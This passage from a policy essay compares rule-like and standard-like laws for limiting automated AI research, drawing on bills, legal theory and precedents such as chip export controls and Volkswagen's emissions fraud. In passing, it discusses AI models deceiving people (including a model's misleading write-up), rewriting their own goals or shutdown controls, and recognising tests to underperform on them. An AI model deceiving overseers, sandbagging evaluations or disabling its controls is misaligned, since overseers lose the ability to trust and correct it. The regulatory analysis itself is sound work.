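- approaches to AI other than machine learning;
- advances in manufacturing chips relevant to AI;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Under the list, nobody has to decide how much of the work AI did, but other questions remain. In the sixth case, nobody knows beforehand which of the agents' twenty training methods "would improve" a model, so an inspector could treat all twenty as restricted or only those that succeed. It is also unclear whether the list covers a university group that speeds up the training of a small weather model with a technique that happens to work for frontier models too, or a factory that develops a manufacturing process for phone chips that also suits AI processors.

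A new body, the Research Controls division, would classify each listed research activity as Controlled, which governments must monitor, or Banned, which they must prevent. The article gives no test for separating the two. The division, made up of a representative from each country in the treaty, would interpret the categories and the boundary between them, and could change both.

This is an unusual standard because researchers could ask the division for a ruling before they began. Over the years, its rulings might come to resemble a set of rules, but the division could also ban next year what it permits today. The drafters had some reason to want that flexibility. They note that AlphaGo, a leading AI system of 2016, does not fit neatly into the stages by which developers now make models, and a fixed list written that year would be outdated by now.

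The ban would also prohibit funding, teaching or publishing Banned research. Article VIII requires each country to prevent such research within its borders but sets no punishments of its own.

### Bans that depend on a new agency

Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models that "recursively self-improve" and models that rewrite their own goals or the controls for containing them and shutting them down. This description comes from *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026), which relies on a summary that Khanna gave to CNBC in September. The ban would last until federal safeguards existed and a new agency approved the activity. The agency would focus on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, license the training and deployment of models, and receive reports from independent auditors inside every frontier lab.

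Which companies are covered depends largely on the meaning of "recursively self-improve". Anthropic itself has used the term in two senses, one that covers the leading labs and one that covers nobody. Licensing removes some of this uncertainty, since a company knows whether it holds a licence. It also moves some of the difficulty to the application, when the agency has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough.

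Khanna's criminal penalties are defined more precisely than the ban. Employees could face prosecution for disabling safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or for knowingly deploying an unauthorised system. Whether someone switched off logging is mostly a question of fact, and an engineer can understand the prohibition without having to decide what counts as self-improvement.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, takes a broader approach and gives two definitions of the AI the bill would ban. The first covers AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

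The first definition doesn't specify whether the human is an average adult or an expert, or how many tasks count as a broad range. If the human is an average adult and the tasks are done at a desk, a prosecutor could argue that the leading models of late 2026 already qualify. The second definition describes a final outcome, and no company or regulator could safely run the test that would decide whether a system meets it. The lawyer's essay on AGI bans identified the same fault.

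As a partial remedy, the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists these as a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Regulators could test for these before any catastrophe. But the deception criterion is easy to meet, and GPT-5.6 Sol might already have met it with its misleading write-up for Epoch AI.

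Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules for reviewing models. Developers would then submit plans to the department before building a model and get its approval before releasing one to the public. People who violated or tried to circumvent the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But an AI developer, unlike someone building a nuclear weapon, could violate the bill without knowing it, and fair notice matters a great deal when the penalty is prison.

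Some people who share the sponsors' fears think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". Others, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The sponsors answer that their bill would make such agreements a goal of American policy. Casar adds that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that no other industry sets its own limits based on its own tolerance for risk. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it would be irresponsible to let them continue. These replies all defend the bill against the charge that it is too strict, and someone who accepted them could still want a clearer definition of what it forbids.

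### Caps, duties and negotiations

State Senator Josh Becker introduced California's Keeping Human Control of AI Act on December 7. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs could devote to recursive self-improvement, and the state's Office of Emergency Services would adjust the cap every quarter. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that developers would publish monthly reports, open to independent verification, on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The office could also delay a company's internal use of models that automate AI research, after making findings and considering less burdensome options.

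A percentage cap requires judgment, as a standard does, because someone has to sort the computing into categories before calculating the share. The processor-hours in the safety project could count as risk reduction or as research. The cap would also allow more self-improvement as companies grew. Under a 20% cap, a lab with ten million processor-hours a month could use two million for self-improvement, or four million if it doubled its supply of chips. The quarterly adjustments could correct for this, but companies would then be following a number that changes four times a year.

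KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports that a California legislative package introduced on December 7 would establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency plans for shutting down unsafe systems.

In September, leading figures in state AI policy in New York, California and Illinois proposed a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", according to *AI Regulation Push Demands Verified Development Pacing* (Mills, 2026). Developers would have to negotiate shared timelines with policymakers, and independent organisations would verify compliance. The framework is neither a rule nor a standard until the parties agree on its terms, which could be as precise as a 90-day wait or as loose as a promise to proceed carefully. Requiring outside verification would still be a real change from letting companies vouch for themselves.

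The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, from Representatives George Whitesides and Pat Harrigan, would not forbid anything. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides' office, lists three provisions. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would track how well AI systems develop later models by themselves. Federal evaluators could ask companies with government testing agreements for internal figures, including estimates of how much work is completed without human review. Federal pre-release tests of new models would cover their ability to do AI research alone.

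Whitesides says Washington is "flying blind". The figures would help with several disputes about thresholds, but they would not settle what counts as review. For example, a company whose employee spends three minutes on each training method could report that a human had reviewed all of them.

Senators negotiating a separate bill have considered a nearly pure standard. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) describes a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators also want a power to block unsafe models and to override state AI laws. Such a duty could cover automated research without mentioning it, and developers would learn what was reasonable as the secretary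 accepted or rejected their evidence.

In his December post, Amodei argues that an agency that can block any model at will may become lax about what it approves, because nobody forces it to follow a rigorous process. He says an agency that must defend its decisions in court tends in practice to be more demanding. He concedes that Anthropic is not impartial here, and 凤凰网's translation includes no example of either kind of agency.

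### The proposals compared

The table runs from the most rule-like proposal to the most standard-like. The draft treaty appears twice because its two limits are so different. The two proposals that would not directly forbid anything come last.

| Proposal | What it would restrict | What needs judgement | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty: training | Runs above 10²⁴ operations | What counts as one run | Governments and the treaty's agency |
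| Anthropic's trial | Using a new model for capabilities research for 14 days | When training ends, which models advance the frontier, what research aims at | Anthropic |
| Amodei's proposed law | Using a much more capable model to enhance later ones for 60 to 90 days | "Significantly greater", and what enhances a later model | A qualified agency |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act | The share of computing power that five labs spend on self-improvement | Which work counts as self-improvement, and the level of the cap | California's Office of Emergency Services |
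| Human Control Over AI Act | Self-improving models without approval | What self-improvement is, and which safeguards suffice | A new federal agency |
| Draft treaty: research | Five categories of research | What falls in each category, and what to ban | The Research Controls division |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI at or above human level, or able to disempower humanity | Almost every term in the definition | A new federal department and the courts |
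| Senate duty of care | Failing to take reasonable steps against harm | What is reasonable | The commerce secretary |
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Nothing | What counts as human review | CAISI |
| Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework | Nothing until the parties agree | All the terms | Negotiators, then independent verifiers |

Some neighbouring rows could change places. Khanna's ban would move up if the bill defined self-improvement by a list of activities, and California's cap would move down if the Office of Emergency Services used its discretion freely. The limit in the top row is precise partly because it applies whether or not the research is automated. It would stop a large training run designed entirely by people, but it would allow agents to invent training methods as long as they tested them in runs below 10²⁴ operations.

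## When does legal theory favour a rule, and when a standard?

Between 1927 and 1934 the US Supreme Court tried both a rule and a standard for what a driver must do before crossing a railway line.

### Two railway crossings

In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned a jury's award of damages to the widow of Nathan Goodman, who was killed by a train while driving a truck over a crossing he knew. It was daylight, but by his widow's account a building hid the line until he was about twenty feet from the first rail. He had slowed to five or six miles an hour, and the train was travelling at sixty or more. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near must stop and get out of the vehicle, though stopping and looking would usually be enough. Juries generally decide what counts as due care,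 but Holmes thought that when the proper conduct was clear, courts should lay it down "once for all". He called such a requirement a standard, though in today's terms it is much closer to a rule.

Seven years later the Court heard a case that the rule did not suit. John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois, came to a crossing with four tracks, where a string of parked box cars blocked his view. He stopped, looked, listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove into the path of a passenger train. The lower courts ruled against him because of Goodman's case. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934), explained that getting out to look might have been useless, because a train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds. A train that was still out of sight when Pokora looked could have reached the crossing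 by the time he got back in and drove onto it. Getting out might even have been dangerous, because the box cars could have rolled into the truck if he had left it on the side track. Cardozo limited Holmes's rule and left a jury to decide whether Pokora had been reasonably careful.

Cardozo agreed that Goodman should have lost, because the train had been in plain view over the last eighteen feet. A duty of reasonable care would therefore have produced the same result. Holmes's more precise duty changed the result only when judges applied it to a crossing unlike the one he had considered.

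Cardozo accepted that courts sometimes fix what prudent people must do, but he thought they should take such duties from ordinary practice, and be most careful when there is "no background of experience". A duty to get out of the car and inspect a railway line had no such basis, because hardly anyone did it. Practice is even less settled in automated AI research, where Anthropic describes its own 14-day wait as an experiment. This is a reason not to fix duties yet. However, Cardozo could send Pokora's case to jurors who were familiar with driving, whereas few judges or officials have ever supervised agents that invent training methods. An adjudicator might therefore know as little about careful practice as the legislature does.

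Illinois, meanwhile, required every train to sound its bell or whistle from at least eighty rods (a quarter of a mile) before a crossing until it reached the crossing. The law thus set a precise rule for the railway company, whose trains approached crossings in the same way every day, and a standard for drivers, whose situations varied.

### Counting the decisions

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, gives an economic reason for such differences. On this account, a legislature that writes a rule has to study the problem before anyone acts. Under a standard, a court has to study it in each case, and so does anyone who wants to predict the court's decision. The more often a question comes up, the stronger the case for answering it once, in advance, with a rule.

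Suppose writing a rule costs 20 units and applying it costs 0.2 per decision. A standard costs only 5 to write, but each decision costs 2.0 because both sides bring experts and argue about what was reasonable. After *n* decisions, the rule has cost 20 + 0.2*n* and the standard 5 + 2.0*n*, so the rule becomes cheaper after about 8 decisions. If AI models change so much that the legislature has to write the rule twice, the rule costs 40 + 0.2*n*, and the break-even point rises to about 19.

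Mistakes also have a cost. Suppose the rule gives the wrong answer in 20% of cases and the standard in 10%, and each mistake costs *E*. A decision then costs 0.2 + 0.2*E* under the rule and 2.0 + 0.1*E* under the standard. If a mistake costs 10, the rule still becomes cheaper overall, but after about 19 decisions instead of 8. If a mistake costs more than 18, each decision is cheaper under the standard. Since the standard was also cheaper to write, it then costs less overall however many decisions are made.

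If mistakes are left out of the calculation, whether a rule or a standard would cost less for AI research depends on how often the rule would need rewriting. Few companies train frontier models, so an agency might decide only five disputes a year, which seems to favour a standard. Even so, a rule written once would cost less in total than a standard in under two years. A rule rewritten every year never would, because it would cost 21 units a year, while the standard, once written, would cost 10.

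The answer changes if the count includes decisions that never reach an agency. Engineers have to know whether an experiment is legal before they start it. Suppose five companies each make 20 such decisions every working day, or about 25,000 a year in total. Suppose also that working out what a standard requires costs a thousandth of a unit more than checking a rule. The standard then costs the companies an extra 25 units a year, and the rule is cheaper even if the legislature rewrites it every year. If the legislature had to rewrite it every six months, the standard would again be cheaper, at 35 units a year against 41 for the rule. So the result depends on both the number of decisions and how fast the technology changes, and nobody has measured either for a law of this kind.

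Precedent can make a standard cheaper to apply. Once a court has decided that a three-minute review of a training method is inadequate, the next company does not need to pay experts to argue the point. But five disputes a year produce few precedents, and a ruling about one generation of agents may help little with the next.

Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how detailed it is. A legislature can write a detailed rule, with a different speed limit for each type of road and weather, and a judge can apply a standard crudely by looking at only one fact. A rule therefore need not be as blunt as a 55-mile limit. A waiting period with exceptions for code completion, data filters and testing for faults would let more harmless work continue than one without exceptions. But it would take longer to write, and some of the exceptions would soon be out of date.

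### Too much caution or too little

So far the calculation has ignored how people respond to a law they cannot predict. In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), Calfee and Craswell modelled a profit-maximising company that does not know exactly where a court will draw the line. Craswell and Calfee followed this with another article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

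In the model, a company chooses how much of a risky activity to carry on, *x*. It gains B(*x*), and others can expect to suffer harm of L(*x*). The best level for society, *x*\*, is the one at which a little more activity would add as much harm as benefit. F(*x*) is the chance that a court finds the company liable at level *x*. If a liable company pays for all the harm, its expected profit is B(*x*) − F(*x*)L(*x*). At *x*\*, the company's gain from going slightly further is

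[1 − F(*x*\*)] L′(*x*\*) − F′(*x*\*) L(*x*\*),

where L′ is the extra harm and F′ the extra chance of liability that come with a little more activity. The part before the minus sign is the extra harm that the company expects to escape paying for, and it tempts the company to go too far. The part after it is the increased risk of having to pay the whole bill, which encourages the company to hold back. If the two parts are equal, the company chooses the right level. Otherwise it does too much or too little.

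In an invented example, a company can automate its research lightly, moderately or heavily. A discerning court would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of finding it liable, respectively. For a court that could hardly tell the three levels apart, the chances would be 10%, 15% or 20%.

| Automation | Company's gain | Expected harm to others | Gain minus harm | Expected profit, discerning court | Expected profit, undiscerning court |
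|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 65 | 30 | 35 | 62 | 62 |
| Moderate | 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 74 |
| Heavy | 88 | 55 | 33 | 38.5 | 77 |

Moderate automation is best for society, and the company would choose it under a clear rule that allowed it and made the company pay for all the harm from anything heavier. The company chooses light automation when it faces the discerning court, because holding back greatly reduces its chance of liability. It automates heavily when it faces the undiscerning court, since holding back has little effect on what that court will do.

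An adjudicator of AI research could easily resemble the undiscerning court. Even METR could only place Anthropic's speed-up within a wide range. An agency with less access would struggle to tell a careful company from a slightly careless one, so companies would have little reason to be careful. Better records would help even if they did not make the standard more precise, because a company's chance of liability would depend more on what it had done.

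The penalty for a slight breach also matters. Courts sometimes make a defendant pay only for the harm beyond what the law allowed. A company that barely crosses the line then owes almost nothing, so it gains little from keeping a safe distance. Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty under this arrangement can only make companies too careless. A large fixed penalty tends to make them too cautious. The bill from Sanders and Casar combines long prison terms with a vague definition of banned AI. If staying well away from that definition lowered the risk of prosecution, then under the model, developers would give up a good deal of harmless research, which some supporters might find acceptable.

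A common proposal to offset weak enforcement is to multiply the penalty, so that if courts catch one violator in four, each one caught pays four times the harm. Calfee and Craswell find that this multiplier is correct when violators pay only for the excess harm. When they pay for all the harm, it is too high, and the correct multiplier may even be less than 1. An agency could instead announce a stricter or looser standard than it wants companies to meet. Companies would usually move in the same direction but by less, so the agency would have to exaggerate, and it would be hard to know by how much.

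Large companies may prefer a rule simply because it is clear. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of later research, Baker and Raskolnikov report that uncertainty harms firms when regulators are more likely to pursue larger breaches. They therefore find it unsurprising that large, well-advised corporations will accept less favourable rules so long as the rules are clear. An AI company's support for a fixed waiting period is thus weak evidence that the period is too short and no evidence that it is long enough, since the company gains from the clarity either way.

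### Keeping a rule that misfires

A rule gives certainty only if the people applying it follow it even when it seems wrong. In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer examined why anyone would do that. For example, a restaurant might ban dogs because they annoy customers. The ban would keep out even a quiet, well-trained dog that would annoy nobody. The owner could let staff admit any dog that seemed harmless, but that would replace the ban with a standard.

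For Schauer, following a rule means treating it as a reason to act even when breaking it would better serve its purpose. People can sensibly accept this if they distrust whoever would otherwise make the exceptions. Suppose a rule gives the right answer in 80 of 100 cases. An official who may depart from it corrects 15 of the 20 mistakes but makes 25 new ones by granting exceptions to people who did not deserve them, which leaves only 70 right answers. The official is right that the rule is sometimes wrong, but the public is still better off if the official obeys it.

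This is a strong argument for rigid limits inside an AI company. On day ten of a 90-day wait, for example, engineers might believe the new model could fix a security flaw in its successor. An exception would look harmless, and it may well be. But the people judging it might be tired, eager for the next model to succeed, and worried about a competitor that released something better the week before. They would find other exceptions just as persuasive the next day. Under Anthropic's voluntary wait, the company that would benefit from an exception also decides whether to make one.

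The argument is weaker when an independent agency grants the exceptions, because it has less to gain from them, and when a misfire does serious damage. Making a restaurant turn away a quiet dog is a small loss, but a 90-day delay in using a new model to strengthen the defences of later models might be a large one. On Schauer's reasoning, a drafter has to compare the rule's mistakes with those of the people who would depart from it, but that reasoning can't determine which will be worse. Cardozo preferred to trust the jury after seeing how Holmes's rule affected Pokora.

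### Planning around a rule

Tax lawyers have particular reason to worry about gaps in precise rules. In Kaplow's analysis, a legislature can reasonably leave a case out of a rule if it is so rare that the effort of dealing with it would outweigh the harm from occasional mistakes. David Weisbach, in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), argues that this reasoning fails when people can choose which case they fall into. If a rule treats a rare transaction too generously, it becomes common as advisers find it and sell it to their clients.

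Suppose a country taxes the sale of a building but not its rental. The legislature ignores 99-year leases because hardly anyone grants them. Owners who would have sold then grant 99-year leases, with all the rent paid on the first day. If the legislature taxes leases of 99 years or more, owners offer leases of 98 years. Each amendment makes the law longer and creates another boundary, so the law may end up complicated and still easy to avoid. Weisbach proposes backing the rules with a broad standard so that the rules can stay simple.

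AI companies would have similar opportunities. A waiting period might bar a company from using a new model in research but allow it to sell the model to customers. During the wait, the company could collect the model's answers to millions of technical questions, train its previous model on them, and use the improved version for research. A legislature could forbid that method, but the companies' engineers would probably find another before the amendment passed.

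In the worked example, such planning raises the rule's error rate. At a 20% error rate, with each mistake costing 10 units, the rule was cheaper than the standard after about 19 decisions. If companies rearrange their work until the rule gives the wrong answer 40% of the time, each decision costs 4.2 units under the rule and 3.0 under the standard, so the rule never becomes cheaper.

A frontier developer has a stronger incentive to plan in this way than most taxpayers do. Legal fees of a few million dollars are small beside the cost of a training run, and even a month's lead may be worth far more. But there are only a handful of these companies, so a regulator can watch each one closely, which no tax office can do with millions of taxpayers.

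Good lawyers also help a company under a standard. If the law requires a "reasonable" delay, they can commission studies of how expensive delay would be, select the internal figures that support them, and keep the rest confidential as trade secrets. The agency may have no independent way to check. Weisbach's argument therefore favours standards only to the extent that an adjudicator can see through such evidence more easily than a legislature can close gaps in a rule.

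### Harm too large to pay for

All these comparisons assume that somebody eventually pays for the harm. Steven Shavell considered cases where nobody does in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), which compares holding people liable for accidents with regulating what they do beforehand. Liability works better when the people running an activity understand its risks better than officials do, and it takes less work to administer because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when a defendant could not pay for the damage or when victims would probably never sue.

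For example, a company worth $500 billion might run research with a 1% chance of causing $50 trillion of damage, which is an expected harm of $500 billion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. If it cares only about profit, it will spend at most $5 billion to remove the risk, even though removing it would be worth up to $500 billion. Raising the damages would make no difference, since the company could not pay them.

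The earlier table also changes if the company can pay only a limited amount. With its losses capped at 15 units, heavy automation brings an expected profit of 74.5 even in front of the discerning court, compared with 72.5 for moderate automation and 63.5 for light. The company had been too cautious under the threat of liability, but with this limit it becomes too reckless. The worst outcomes that people fear from AI, such as the loss of human control, might also leave no working court in which to sue.

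Anyone who takes those outcomes seriously should therefore want the law to act before the harm, but that law need not be a precise rule. Shavell compares state intervention before and after an accident, and a standard can apply before one. An agency that licenses research only if the safeguards are "adequate" applies a standard in advance, as the agency in Khanna's bill would. A court can apply a precise rule afterwards, by fining a company that used its new model on day 80 of a 90-day wait. Most of Shavell's argument is about duties to pay damages, so it counts more heavily against relying on a duty of care enforced by lawsuits than against a licence with vague conditions.

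Judging in advance has its own drawbacks. The agents in the sixth case propose a new batch of training methods every 20 hours. If an agency needed 30 days to rule on each batch, each cycle would take a month. Shavell's point about knowledge also applies, since the company usually understands its experiments better than the agency does. A fixed waiting period avoids individual rulings by delaying every experiment equally, whether it is dangerous or trivial.

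### Which mistakes matter most

The worked example treated every mistake as equally bad. That is probably its least realistic assumption for AI research, because permitting a catastrophic project is much worse than stopping a harmless one.

Suppose 100 projects come up for decision. A rule gets 20 of them wrong, all by stopping harmless projects. If each of those mistakes does 5 units of harm, the total is 100. Under a standard, the adjudicator gets only 10 wrong, stopping nine harmless projects, which does 45 units of harm, and allowing one dangerous project. The rule is better if the dangerous project does more than 55 units of harm, even though the rule makes twice as many mistakes. That threshold is very low, since a dangerous project could cause a catastrophe and stopping a harmless one delays an experiment.

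That result depends on the rule stopping every dangerous project. If 2 of the rule's 20 mistakes are dangerous projects that fall outside its wording, and each costs *D*, its mistakes cost 90 + 2*D*, compared with 45 + *D* under the standard. The standard is then better however large *D* is. Fear of catastrophe is therefore a reason to prefer a broad rule with few gaps, and a reason to avoid a narrow one that a company can easily get around.

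Häggström and Amodei would put very different values on *D*. No theory of legal drafting can settle that disagreement or predict how many dangerous projects would get past each form of law. That number depends on how companies behave near a limit and how well adjudicators judge what they see. There is evidence on both from other fields.

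## How do firms behave near a precise threshold?

Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm reaches 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council, for example, and prepare a formal plan before making large numbers of people redundant. A firm with 49 employees doesn't have these duties, so hiring one more person can cost it far more than that person's salary. Economists have used this threshold to study how firms respond to a precise limit. Limits on chip exports, car emissions and embryo research provide other evidence.

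### French firms with 49 employees

Every economy has many small firms and few large ones, and the number of firms usually falls in a regular pattern as size increases. Microeconomic Insights' *Why small isn't always beautiful* explains that a graph of the number of firms against their size is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. To measure bunching, researchers use this line to estimate how many firms to expect at each size near the threshold, then compare the estimates with the actual counts.

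Suppose the number of firms is inversely proportional to the square of their size, and 1,000 firms have 40 employees. There should then be about 666 firms with 49 employees and 640 with 50. If the real counts are 900 and 400, there are 234 more firms than expected just below the threshold and 240 fewer just above it.

The number of French firms drops at 50 employees, but there is no such drop in the American data. An article on an LSE blog shows another drop in France at ten employees, where other rules begin to apply. A preference for round numbers could not explain the drop at 50, since it would produce extra firms at 50 rather than 49.

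*Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses data on French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what the rules cost. If a firm productive enough to employ 60 people stays at 49, it presumably expects the rules to cost more than it would earn by growing. The paper estimates that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour and lowered GDP by 3.4%, or by 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, while small firms gained.

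Later research casts doubt on how much of this bunching was real. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, compared the headcounts that employers declare on tax documents with headcounts reconstructed from individual workers' social security records. The peak at 49 appears in the declared figures but not in the reconstructed ones. Many employers had apparently grown past 50 workers but declared fewer than 50. If so, the estimated economic cost is less reliable, because a firm that employs 55 people and declares 49 has not given up any growth.

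*Do firms under report their workforce as having 49 employees*, from the French policy research institute IPP, suggests why this was easy. The legal headcount is difficult to calculate and is not public, so some obligations depend in practice on the number the employer declares. Firms also appear to risk little by misreporting it. Much the same is true of the processor-hours that an AI company's agents use. A regulator who relied on the company's own total would be in the same position as the French tax office, and would need an equivalent of the social security records, such as logs from the computers.

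### Chips designed to fit the limit

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. A chip needed a licence if it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power (trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number). Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training AI models, met both conditions.

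Within about a month, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which did arithmetic as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes a second. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so slowing the links was enough to avoid it. Slower links hinder the training of large models, but engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the faster H100 whose links Nvidia had also slowed.

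The department closed this gap in October 2023, a year after the original rule. It dropped the condition on links and added one on processing power per square millimetre, so that a company could not get around the rule by selling several smaller chips for customers to combine. Nvidia then designed the H20. The limit for a chip of its density was a score of 2,400, and the H20 scored 2,368.

| Chip | Processing score | Links to other chips (gigabytes a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
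|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | 3.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | 4.8 |

The H20 had less than a sixth of the H100's processing score, which made it a poor chip for training. But its memory was faster, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model, so the H20 was better than the H100 at some of that work. This matters for automated research because it involves running trained models as agents that write code and propose experiments.

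In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20 as well, citing its memory and links, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion. By August the government had agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much stronger H200, with the government taking 25%. A January 2026 rule provided for case-by-case review of chips that scored below 21,000 and had memory slower than 6.5 terabytes a second. Nvidia had designed the A800 and H20 to fit earlier limits, but the government set these limits at levels that the existing H200 already met comfortably.

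The controls did keep Nvidia's best chips out of legal trade with China for three years. They would have worked better if the first rule had anticipated the A800, a cut-down chip that was a simple way around it. Customers bought such chips for most of a year before the department revised the rule. A 90-day waiting period with a similar gap could fail for several generations of models before anyone amended it.

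### Volkswagen and the emissions test

American law limited the nitrogen oxides from a new diesel car to 0.07 grams a mile over the car's useful life. Regulators checked compliance largely with a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's diesels passed the test, but some emitted up to 40 times the limit on the road.

Volkswagen's cars contained software that could recognise an emissions test. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's notice of September 2015, the software used the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers, along with the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When the readings matched a test, it ran the emission controls fully, and in other driving it reduced them. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

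Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW they also tested mostly stayed at or below the limit, so it was achievable.

Volkswagen had broken the law, which also prohibited devices that weaken emission controls in normal driving. It pleaded guilty in 2017 and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion. The limit was clear, and a vaguer one would not have helped prevent the fraud. The fraud was possible because the company knew exactly when and how regulators would measure emissions.

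AI rules that depend on a test score would have the same weakness. A developer could train a model to do badly on the published questions that measure skill at AI research, then restore the skill with a little more training. A model that could recognise a test might even hold back without its developer's knowledge. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, recommend including private benchmarks in any official measure of capability, which would make it harder to train for the test. An evaluator could also watch models at work in the company's own research, which would be closer to testing a car on the road.

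### The 14-day limit on human embryos

In 1982, four years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born, the British government set up a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Some people wanted no research on human embryos, while many scientists thought it essential for treating infertility. In 1984 the committee recommended, with some members dissenting, allowing research up to 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament adopted the limit in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

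The fourteen-day limit had a biological basis. At around 15 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking the future axis of the body. Until about then an embryo can still split into twins, so some people think it is not yet an individual. This did not prove that research was acceptable on day 14 and wrong on day 15. Warnock later emphasised a more practical advantage, that everyone can count to fourteen. The Act forbids keeping an embryo after the streak appears and treats the streak as having appeared by the end of the fourteenth day, so courts don't need physical evidence of the streak to enforce the limit.

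A scientist needs a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which inspects laboratories and their records. Breaking the limit can mean up to ten years in prison. The limit is also hard to get round. The laboratory records when fertilisation happened, usually long before anyone has a reason to dispute the date. A scientist cannot learn what happens on day 20 by growing two embryos for ten days each. Under the Act, time spent frozen doesn't count towards the limit, but freezing also stops the embryo's development.

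The 14-day limit on embryo research was also easy to obey because, for decades, laboratories struggled to keep an embryo alive for much more than a week. In 2016 teams at Cambridge and at Rockefeller University in New York grew embryos for about 13 days, and both stopped because of the limit. Rockefeller's restraint is more impressive because no federal statute imposed the limit in the United States, and the researchers were following professional guidelines. Still, most of the rule's excellent record comes from years when nobody could have broken it. A limit on AI research would not have that advantage, since companies could break a 90-day wait on the day it became law.

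In 2023 researchers at the Weizmann Institute in Israel described a structure, grown from stem cells without egg or sperm, that closely resembled a 14-day embryo. The British 14-day limit counts from fertilisation, which never happens in these models, so it is doubtful that the Act covers them. British scientists adopted a voluntary code in 2024 under which a committee considers how long each project may continue, which is closer to a standard. The makers of these models had found another way to study the same stage of development, one the legal definition did not anticipate, and were not necessarily trying to evade the limit.

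Some scientists also want to extend the limit for real embryos to 28 days, and the Authority backed this in November 2024. Many organs begin to form between days 14 and 28, and researchers have little tissue from that period to study. A 28-day limit would be just as clear. But opponents can fairly ask why they should trust the new limit if scientists wanted to change the old one as soon as it restricted their research. Anthropic's wait also happens to be 14 days, but nothing comparable to the primitive streak occurs in a model on day 15, so there would be even less reason to keep that number.

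### How computing-power thresholds age

The best-known precise thresholds in AI law are based on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to developers of models above 10²⁶. Crossing either threshold triggers duties such as assessing and reporting risks, but training is still allowed. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) reported in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that about 20 models exceeded 10²⁵ at the end of 2024, and that no known model exceeded 10²⁶.

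As companies buy more chips, a fixed compute threshold covers more and more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, enough to strain the agencies supervising them. A threshold meant to cover only the frontier therefore has to rise.

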